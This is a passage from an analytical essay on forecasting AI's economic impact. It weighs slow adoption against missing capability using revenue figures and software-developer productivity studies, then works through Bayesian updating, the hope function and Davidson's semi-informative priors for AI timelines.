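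Anthropic's revenue has since grown even faster than that. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 1,127 percent more than a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*), which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. By the end of October 2026, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. In 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* said that reaching even $50 billion in 2028 would be an impressive feat for OpenAI, then the larger company.

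A supporter of continuity can turn such figures into a likelihood ratio. Suppose that on the sudden view, AI's annual revenue just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Four of those six factors of ten lie below $100 billion, so the chance of passing $100 billion without a takeoff is one in three. On the gradual view it is almost certain, so passing that mark without a takeoff shifts the odds about threefold towards the gradual view.

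The result depends almost entirely on the assumed range. Translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year, and computers have done some of it since the 1990s, so nobody should have expected revenue from ordinary AI to stop at a few million dollars. If the range starts at $100 billion, revenue has only just begun to provide a test of the sudden view. I strongly doubt that threefold is right, but some shift towards continuity is reasonable, because Christiano predicted fast-growing sales, while Yudkowsky's view merely allows them.

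The same record also contains evidence for Yudkowsky. He and Christiano had bet on how soon an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky's earlier date proved right. Christiano had said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30 percent to 50 percent. If people in 2021 had been told how capable the models of 2026 would be, most would probably have expected a larger effect on the economy by now. The gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects is larger than the continuity argument suggested, though people disagree about whether slow adoption or missing abilities explain it.

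Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's output. Customers may be paying for experiments that they later abandon, or they may be getting value from AI that far exceeds its price. Growth also usually slows as companies get larger, and Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

The growth rate matters because Christiano's doubling rule stops holding in the simple model of AI and human output at growth of roughly threefold a year. If the industry's revenue kept tripling each year from $130 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in a little under two years and $10 trillion in about four. At $1 trillion, AI sales would be close to 1 percent of world output and growing fast enough to show up clearly in American data. If those data were still flat at that point, they would be much stronger evidence for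 weak links than flat data are today.

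## Is the cause slow adoption or missing capability?

People explain the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects in two ways. Some think AI could already raise productivity a good deal but firms are slow to adopt it. Others think firms would adopt it quickly if it could really do the work. Both explanations fit today's flat productivity figures, but they lead to different forecasts.

Suppose two call centres each use software that settles 5 percent of their calls. The first centre's software can settle half of all calls, but the centre has connected it to only 10 percent of them. The second centre has connected its software to every call, but the software can settle only 5 percent of them. If the software never improves, the first centre can still reach 50 percent by connecting the rest of its calls, while the second will stay at 5 percent. If a new version can settle 80 percent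 of calls, the second centre will rise to 80 percent, and the first will rise to only 8 percent until it connects more.

### The case for slow adoption

Robin Hanson argues in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that AI will take decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth or on the share of people who work. ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology.) He compares today's enthusiasm with that of the late 1990s, when many people said the internet had made the old rules of economics obsolete. Economists replied that firms had needed decades to reorganise around steam, electricity and computers. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right, since the internet did have large effects, but much later than its enthusiasts had promised.

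Andrew McAfee, who also studies general-purpose technologies, expects generative AI to take effect faster because it is so easy to obtain and use. Hanson answers that making money from AI takes far more than easy access and use, and that many people have found it hard.

Hanson worked as an AI researcher during an earlier boom and says he believed the hype. He now thinks he can forecast this boom without following the technical details. This helps protect him from being misled by impressive demonstrations, but it also means he might not notice if AI stopped being a tool that firms have to reorganise to use. He also has few past booms to compare this one with, since he counts only four since 1900, including the present one.

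The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more detailed account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, economic output can change little for years after a much better model appears.

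They don't claim this would hold for every possible AI. Later in 2025 they wrote an article with Kokotajlo and others who think superintelligence could come soon. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match human abilities very broadly, and that such AI would not be normal if it came soon.

### The case for missing capability

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI has had little visible impact because models lack the abilities that most jobs require. He called the slow-adoption explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

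Patel meant the ability to learn on the job. He recalled a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory doesn't have to build a training programme for every small task it gives a new employee. The employee learns the task from a few comments and some practice. Most jobs contain many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

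Patel also pointed out that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn such things on the job soon.

Patel argued that adoption needn't be slow, quoting the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to "integrate into the economy immediately". Human-level AI could do whatever they do. Patel thought firms could take on such an AI even more easily than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. A firm could also run another copy of an AI that had already worked well, avoiding the risk of hiring a bad candidate.

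The comparison with immigrants is a good argument about AI that can do everything a skilled immigrant can, but it describes present AI less well. Immigrants fit in quickly partly because firms have designed their jobs for people, though a foreign doctor may still wait years for a licence. An AI that can't learn on the job doesn't fit those jobs, so the firm has to adapt the work to the AI. Much of the slow reorganisation Hanson describes may therefore be needed because AI lacks the ability to learn on the job, as Patel says, and the lag could shrink as AI improves.

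Patel also cited revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thought firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. He said AI companies' revenue was 10,000 times smaller than those wages. That overstated the gap, since it implies revenue below $10 billion a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI together already earned more than that. A gap of about a thousandfold still supports his point. But low revenue could come from either missing capability or slow adoption, because firms that are slow to adopt a capable product don't pay for it either.

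### What each cause predicts

The two explanations differ more clearly about what happens next.

| | If capability is the limit | If adoption is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firms get a better model | Gains jump within weeks or months | Gains hardly change at first |
| Firms keep the same model | Gains stop growing once people know the tool | Gains keep growing for years |
| New and old firms do the same work | Gains are similar | Gains are larger in new firms |

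Programming is the best place to test these predictions because programmers use AI heavily, their tools record nearly everything they do, and the release dates of new models are public. But programming is also unusually well suited to AI, so the size of the gains there is a poor guide to the gains in other occupations.

### The company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally check before merging) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

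It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started, and the estimated gain reached 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. It could be due to better models, the software that now reviewed everyone's code, or something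 unrelated to AI.

The announcement itself changed little, and gains grew as people used AI more, which seems to support the adoption view. He and colleagues compare the result with the long wait for computers to raise productivity. But the gain hardly depended on how long developers had been using AI. It was 32 percent after three months, 27 percent after six and 41 percent after nine. It depended instead on how much they used it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. As the researchers acknowledge, productive developers may also use AI more because they have more work to do. A better model would also give everybody a reason to use it more.

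The researchers also found that developers who used AI did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of three new model releases. This would count against the capability view if the test were strong, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the estimates are very imprecise. The method also removes any improvement that reached everyone in the same month. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that the new model changed how people worked.

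The company's code allows a comparison similar to the one between new and old firms. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The adoption view predicts a difference like this, but all the code belongs to one company, with the same managers, rules and budget, so the difference can't come from a young organisation being more flexible than an old one. Old code may be harder for models to understand, and the newer collections also use more modern technology. A fairer test would compare new and old companies that do the same work with the same model.

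### Better models or more practice

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what makes the gains grow. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and measured output in commits, which are saved sets of changes. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI might be using it privately.

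Their best test uses developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. These developers had all had the tool for about the same time, so the researchers could see whether gains grew steadily or jumped when the model changed. Among the first users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain fell back after an early burst, stayed roughly level through two versions of the model, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. Among the first users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, the gain didn't grow after the initial burst, and the underlying model didn't change during the period.

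This is what we would expect if capability were the limit, and it is the most direct evidence available on the question. But the data end in late December 2025, only about a month after Opus 4.5 came out, and part of the jump may have been the burst of activity that developers often have when they try something new. The comparison group also comes from a year earlier, so anything else that changed on GitHub in between counts as an effect of AI.

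For writing code, the evidence therefore leans towards missing capability as the cause. The test by He and colleagues was too weak to rule out a jump, and the Copilot users didn't keep getting more productive through practice alone.

### From code to finished software

The gains are much smaller for finished software, which is what customers pay for. Demirer and colleagues estimate that all three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180 percent, but the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. They attribute the difference to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, another example of weak links.

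| Increase in output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With autocomplete, most of the gain in commits disappeared before the pull request. With agents, more than half of the gain remained at that stage, but most of what remained disappeared before release. Better tools thus seem to have moved the bottleneck to a later stage. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves. The estimates for releases are less certain than the others, because the researchers could include only developers who were already releasing software.

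Finished software doesn't always get used either. Developers added about 100,000 apps to Apple's App Store in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new apps for Android phones and the Chrome browser didn't rise either. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. If people have no time, neither better models nor faster adoption by software firms would do much to increase the use of new apps.

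Software that a company writes for its own use could be different, since it doesn't need to attract outside users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from about 700 firms, including data from the systems where teams mark work as finished. Adopting AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent and lines of code by 30 percent. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often.

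Review can be slow because AI's code isn't reliable enough or because firms haven't changed how they check it. The company that He and colleagues studied changed its checks by relying more on software after the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. When people did review the code, they approved it without comment more often than before.

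Since reversals did not become more common, other firms might be able to remove some of their review bottleneck without waiting for better models. The bottleneck would then be partly an adoption problem. But a count of reversals would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody in the company understands any more. If that damage proves serious, the firms that kept their human reviewers were right to wait for more reliable AI.

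### What firms say holds them back

Executives mostly blame their own organisations. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck 2026), an Axios article, describes a dinner where personnel chiefs discussed why individual gains weren't helping their companies. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on work, told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

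Some of those who blame organisations have a financial interest in doing so. Consultants earn money from helping companies change, and one of those Peck interviewed said his firm was getting a lot of new business this way. Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, listed "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth, which is easier to tell investors than that its product isn't good enough.

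Banks gave a reason that fits both explanations. They fear hackers and having to pay if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. A more reliable agent would make fewer such purchases, but a bank would still want to know who was liable for the rest. Capability and adoption are hard to separate here because the reliability a bank needs depends on the rules it works under.

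### Why Patel changed his mind

At the start of 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

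The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because a researcher can test whether a new method trains a better model without a deep theory of why it does. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do.

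He also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

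None of this evidence concerns the wider economy. Patel also still favors the missing-capability explanation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, eleven days later, he said that models were still worse than people at almost everything and that their poor learning limited their usefulness. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't edit his videos. He did change his mind about how soon models would gain the missing ability.

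This is a large change from December 2025, when he called almost the same route "super implausible". In that version, AI without a child's ability to learn would automate AI research and then discover how to learn. He now expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce generally capable AI that way.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a reasonable test of learning, but doing well on it would not show that a model could learn how a particular laboratory prepares slides.

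### Should a capability sceptic now expect large effects soon?

A forecaster who blames missing capability for the lack of visible impact should expect large economic effects soon after the missing ability arrives. Better mathematics doesn't count as that ability, because weak mathematics never kept firms from handing whole jobs to AI. Models improved enormously in the year to mid-2026, yet the share of working hours that involve AI rose by only about a tenth. So a forecast that follows Patel depends on AI research being automated within a few years, on that research producing AI that learns on the job, and on firms then adopting it as quickly as they hire people. Patel has given new evidence for the first step, but much less for the other two.

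Revenue gives the capability view some support. Patel predicted in December 2025 that AI models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. The industry passed $100 billion within a year, so customers were paying for better models much sooner than he expected. But sales alone don't show that AI makes its buyers more productive.

A forecaster can also protect the capability view from any evidence by naming another missing ability whenever effects turn out small. Patel came close to this in 2025, when he wrote that in 2020 he would have been sure a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. He concluded from the low revenue that his definition of general intelligence had been too narrow, and he expected to revise it again by 2030. Learning from a failed prediction is sensible, but the theory can't be tested by small effects if they are always taken as proof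 of a missing ability. Hanson's view has a similar problem, since a lag of several decades can explain small effects for that whole period.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the ability in advance. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, did so in a debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If AI still can't do these things by the end of 2027, Patel's timetable will look too fast, but his explanation of the small effects could still be right.

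A direct test of the capability explanation would be to give an AI agent an ordinary office job with the same instructions, access and feedback as a new employee. Suppose that by 2029 firms can buy agents that match the employee after six months in many occupations, and that cost less. If missing capability was the limit, both old and new firms should then use agents much more within a year or two, and output per worker should rise after that. If most established firms still used such agents for only a small part of their work in 2031, the capability explanation would have failed.

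Hanson would be wrong if productivity rose quickly across ordinary industries soon after such agents went on sale. Firms could collect evidence before then by keeping some teams on an old model while giving others the new one. If the teams with the old model kept catching up with the others as they reorganised their work, that would support Hanson's view.

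## How can a forecaster turn small effects so far into a probability?

Better AI agents may eventually settle the argument between Patel and Hanson, but forecasters have to give probabilities before then. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far four years without a visible effect on national productivity or employment should move a forecast. The arithmetic is simple, but forecasters have to use judgement to choose the numbers that go into it.

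### Bayes' rule

Suppose a courier thinks a customer is equally likely to be at home or out. The courier rings the bell and nobody answers. If the customer is out, nobody will ever answer. If the customer is at home, there is a 20 percent chance that they don't hear the bell. The lack of an answer is therefore 0.2 times as likely if the customer is at home as if they are out. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is:

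odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The courier begins with odds of 1 that the customer is at home and ends with odds of 0.2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.2 / 1.2, or 17 percent.

If the bell is so faint that people at home miss it 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and the probability that the customer is at home falls only from 50 to 47 percent. The lack of an answer is good evidence that the customer is out only if a customer at home would probably have answered.

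Not seeing an effect is evidence against it, but only weak evidence when the effect would be hard to see. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally, but it's a sensible warning in such cases. For example, if two species share an ancestor, animals intermediate between them must once have lived, but few animals leave fossils, and people have found only some of those. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore only weak evidence against a common ancestor, even though finding one would be strong evidence for it.

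A forecaster also has to consider rival explanations. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that an observation can be very improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. Such an observation can only favour one hypothesis over another. Someone who argues that flat productivity figures would be surprising if AI were about to transform the economy therefore also has to show that they would be less surprising under a rival hypothesis.

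### A worked example with three views

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster considers three possibilities: AI disappoints, AI turns out to be an ordinary general-purpose technology, or AI transforms the economy within ten years. They give each a starting probability based on what AI can do as of late 2026, setting aside the national figures for productivity and employment. For each possibility, they then estimate the chance that those figures would show no visible effect by now.

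| | Probability beforehand | Chance of no visible effect by now | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 30% | 98% | 29.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary general-purpose technology | 50% | 90% | 45.0% | 52% |
| Transformation within ten years | 20% | 60% | 12.0% | 14% |

With more than two possibilities, it is easier to multiply each probability by its likelihood and divide each product by the sum of the products, which here is 86.4 percent. The odds form gives the same answer. The first two possibilities have an average likelihood of 93 percent, so the likelihood ratio for transformation is 60/93, or 0.65. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.16, which is a probability of 14 percent.

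A visible effect would have raised the forecaster's probability of transformation from 20 to 59 percent. This rise would have been much larger than the fall from seeing no effect, because a visible effect was much less likely, at under 14 percent. Weighted by their likelihood, the two possible updated probabilities average to the original 20 percent, as they must if the forecaster has no reason to expect the evidence to raise or lower the probability on balance.

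The result depends heavily on the 60 percent. This table changes that number and keeps everything else the same:

| Chance of no visible effect by now, if transformation is coming within ten years | Probability of transformation afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 3% |

Two people who agree about the data and both started at 20 percent can therefore end up at 14 and 3 percent, because they disagree about what the economy would look like a few years before a transformation. Debating how transformations begin might settle that disagreement, but another year of looking at the same figures won't.

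The result also depends on the starting probability, and modest evidence does little to narrow disagreement between forecasters. Under the original likelihoods, someone who began at 50 percent, with the other two possibilities reduced in proportion, would fall to 39 percent, while someone who began at 5 percent would fall to 3 percent.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The statistical power of four years of productivity figures helps set the likelihoods for the two less dramatic possibilities. If AI is a disappointment, there is a 2 percent chance that the figures would show an effect by false alarm, and so a 98 percent chance that they would show none. If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it has already been adding a percentage point a year, which the figures would show 27 percent of the time, and that otherwise it has added almost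 nothing. The chance of an apparent effect is then about 10 percent, and the chance of none is about 90 percent.

The chance of seeing no visible effect by now if transformation is coming is harder to estimate, because transformation could happen in very different ways. AI might cause moderate growth for years beforehand, as Christiano expected, or it might have almost no effect until late. Suppose the forecaster divides the 20 percent probability of transformation equally between a gradual and a sudden one, and puts the chance of no visible effect by now at 25 percent if it is gradual and 95 percent if it is sudden. The average is 60 percent.

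Applying Bayes' rule separately to gradual and sudden transformation is more useful than applying it to transformation as a whole. The probability of a gradual transformation falls from 10 to 3 percent, while the probability of a sudden one rises from 10 to 11 percent. After seeing flat figures, this forecaster should therefore think that a transformation is less likely, but that if one does come, it will probably come with less warning. Anyone who still gives transformation a high probability after years of flat figures, but expects plenty of warning, should check whether those beliefs are consistent.

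### The hope function

The three-view example treats four quiet years as a single observation, but forecasters also want to know how their expectations should change with each additional quiet year. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) examine this with a simple puzzle.

A person is looking for a letter. Their assistant puts letters in the desk 80 percent of the time, and the desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter. The person opens four drawers and doesn't find it. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and that it is in the next drawer?

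Let *L₀* be the original probability that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers, and *i* the number already searched. The probability *L* that the letter is somewhere in the desk, and the probability *S* that it is in the next drawer, are:

L = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

S = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
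| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. Suppose the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. The chance that it is in an unlocked drawer starts at 80 percent, as before, and the chance that it is in the first drawer opened is 10 percent. After four empty drawers, six remain, and four of those are unlocked. The chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is now 4/6, or about 67 percent, and the chance that it is in the next one is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

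Waiting works the same way. A geneticist told Falk and colleagues about waiting for a call that his dean had said might come between ten and eleven one morning. By half past ten, he thought the call was less likely to come at all, but he was more nervous about starting any work that a call would ruin. Falk and colleagues point out that both reactions were correct.

The researchers tested 61 psychology undergraduates and older high-school students with the desk puzzle and a similar one about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 correctly answered that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers.

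In about two-thirds of the answers, people kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some insisted that the letter had an 80 percent chance of being in the desk however many drawers they found empty. Others kept each unopened drawer at 10 percent and subtracted 10 points for every empty one, which left the desk at 40 percent after four drawers. The researchers suggest that people treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it should have described what the searcher knew. Some had also learned in statistics classes that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and wrongly applied this to drawers.

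People did better on the version with locked drawers. A third of a new group solved it, as did about half of a later group in Jerusalem. But when the researchers then gave the same people the bus puzzle, which has the same solution, none of them solved it. Knowing the method in one setting evidently doesn't keep people from making the mistake in another.

AI forecasters can lower their probabilities too little or too much after years without visible impact. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance of a productivity boom within twenty years of ChatGPT, spread evenly over those years. After four years without a boom, the forecaster should put the chance of one by the original deadline at 76 percent, and the chance of one in the next year should have risen from 4 to 4.8 percent. Staying at 80 percent ignores the four quiet years, while subtracting 4 points for each of them lowers the forecast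 too fast.

### Why the next year's chance can rise or fall

The rise in short-term hope isn't a general law. It depends on how the forecaster originally spread the probability over time:

chance for the next year = probability originally given to that year / probability not yet ruled out

Every quiet year makes the bottom of this fraction smaller. If the forecaster gave each year the same probability, the top stays the same and the result rises. But suppose they gave 40 percent to the first year, 20 to the second, 10 to the third and so on, which also adds up to 80 percent. After one quiet year the chance for the next falls from 40 to 33 percent, since 20/60 is a third. After two it is 25 percent, and after three it is 17 percent. In general, the chance rises from one year to the next only if

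next year's original probability / this year's original probability > 1 − this year's chance

An even spread also needs a deadline, because 80 percent spread evenly over an endless series of years would leave each year with nothing. If the forecaster spreads the same 80 percent over forty years, the chance for the next year rises from 2 percent to only 2.2 percent after four quiet years, less than half of what it would be with a twenty-year deadline.

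Each failed attempt must also rule something out. Falk and colleagues imagine a man who comes home drunk with two similar bunches of keys and can't remember which keys he has already tried. If someone searched the desk this way, opening drawers at random and sometimes reopening one, four failures would lower the probability that the letter is in the desk to 70 percent, and the chance of finding it on the next attempt from 10 to about 9 percent.

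### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Some forecasters think AI is more like the drunk man's search. On this view, each failure is mainly evidence that the task is harder than people thought, and doesn't cross a date off a list of possible ones. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses a model of this kind to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

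Davidson treats each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. The oldest method for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. After *m* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(*m* + 2) chance of success. But by this rule, researchers in 1956 should have seen a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If each attempt is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent.

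The rule gives such odd results because it leaves out everything people know about similar cases. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares using it to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for about another month. Most buildings last for years, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt, *p₁*. After *m* failures, the chance for the next attempt is:

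1 / (1/p₁ + m)

Suppose *p₁* is 1/100. The forecaster then begins as if they had watched 100 attempts and seen one success, which Davidson calls a "virtual success". After the 64 real failures between 1956 and 2020, they have one success in 164 attempts, so the chance for the next year is 1/164. Adding up the yearly chances gives a 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

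The forecaster chooses *p₁* by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. Scientists have often achieved such goals within a few decades, so Davidson wanted to allow at least a 5 percent chance of success in the first 50 years, which makes *p₁* at least about 1/1000. But he counted only two earlier developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Because such developments are rare, he concluded that *p₁* should be no more than about 1/100. His preferred value was 1/300, and he called the whole procedure "highly subjective".

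This choice matters more than the record of failure. If *p₁* is 1/1000, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1064. Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 were a reason to put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 15 percent, but not below 5 percent. Anyone who went lower had assumed from the start that AGI would be extremely hard, or was using other evidence.

The same check works for economic effects. If someone has seen no visible effect in four years and puts the chance of one next year at 1 percent, then under Davidson's rule they must have started at 1/96, so the four years barely changed their estimate.

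### Objections to Davidson's model

In Davidson's model, the chance of success is the same every year, but researchers would probably build AGI in stages. Success would then be almost impossible at first and become more likely later. Davidson tested a version with several stages and found that after a few decades its estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. By then, the forecaster can't rule out that only one stage remains.

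That defence is reasonable for a field that began in 1956, but much weaker for economic effects that people have been watching for since 2022. Few companies could have adopted AI and reorganised around it in the first year or two, so a lack of visible effects in those years should lower a forecaster's expectations less than Davidson's rule suggests.

The model also leaves out evidence about how close AI researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. Davidson did this to find out what someone should believe if they knew only that AGI hadn't arrived and how much effort had gone into it. He accepted that for some people, the evidence he left out is the most important they have. So nobody should have used his central estimate of 8 percent for AGI by 2036 as a final forecast, and it is even less useful as one now because AI has improved so much since 2021.

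It is also unclear what should count as an attempt. Davidson tried defining attempts by growth in the number of AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. With his middle assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted research effort and 15 percent when he counted computing power. Under rapid growth, each year contains more attempts, so a forecaster who counts this way has seen more failures but also expects many more attempts soon.

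A yearly probability also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes two people who both start at 1/100. One has a single virtual success and the other has ten, which represents much more confidence in the starting number. After 100 failures, the less confident person is at 1/200 and the more confident one is at 1/110. If a forecaster publishes only the probability, readers can't tell whether the forecaster responded sensibly to later evidence.

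Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report for Davidson's employer, begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. The report's published summary lists the main inputs, but a reader who wants to know why *p₁* is 1/300 and not 1/30 still has to follow a long series of judgements about which historical cases resemble AGI.

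### Which model fits AI's economic effects?

To compare the hope function with Davidson's rule, suppose both start with a 4 percent chance of a visible economic effect in the first year. The forecaster gets this figure from the hope function by spreading a probability of 80 percent evenly over twenty years, and from Davidson's rule by setting *p₁* to 1/25.

| Quiet years so far | Hope function: next year | Hope function: by year 20 | Davidson's rule: next year | Davidson's rule: by year 20 |
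|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 4.0% | 45% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 76% | 3.4% | 36% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 67% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 16 | 11.1% | 44% | 2.4% | 9% |

The two forecasts for the following year differ by only 1.4 percentage points after four years, but after sixteen years one is nearly five times the other. The long-run forecasts differ from the start because Davidson's rule assigns much more probability to effects that arrive after year 20 or never.

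Four quiet years are too few to show which model is better, because their probability was 84 percent under the hope function and 86 percent under Davidson's rule. A forecaster who gave the models equal weight should keep doing so. Sixteen quiet years would have had a probability of 36 percent under the hope function and 60 percent under Davidson's rule, and the forecaster should then shift the weights to about 38 and 62 percent.

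Davidson explains why forecasters have to adjust these weights. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines how likely a button is to make a popping sound each time it is pressed. The chance is 80 percent if the coin landed heads and 1 percent if it landed tails. After one silent press, the probability of heads should fall from 50 to 17 percent. Someone who kept it at 50 percent would give contradictory answers to different questions about later presses, and could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money.

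Knowledge about how the event comes about is a better basis for choosing a model. The hope function fits when there is a deadline, or when similar cases suggest how long the wait should be. For example, if a country must hold an election within five years, each month without one makes an election in the next month more likely. Davidson says his own model is suitable when nothing suggests a particular duration or deadline and the forecaster is deeply uncertain about how hard the task is. It shouldn't replace extrapolation where people can measure progress directly, as they have with the number of transistors on a chip.

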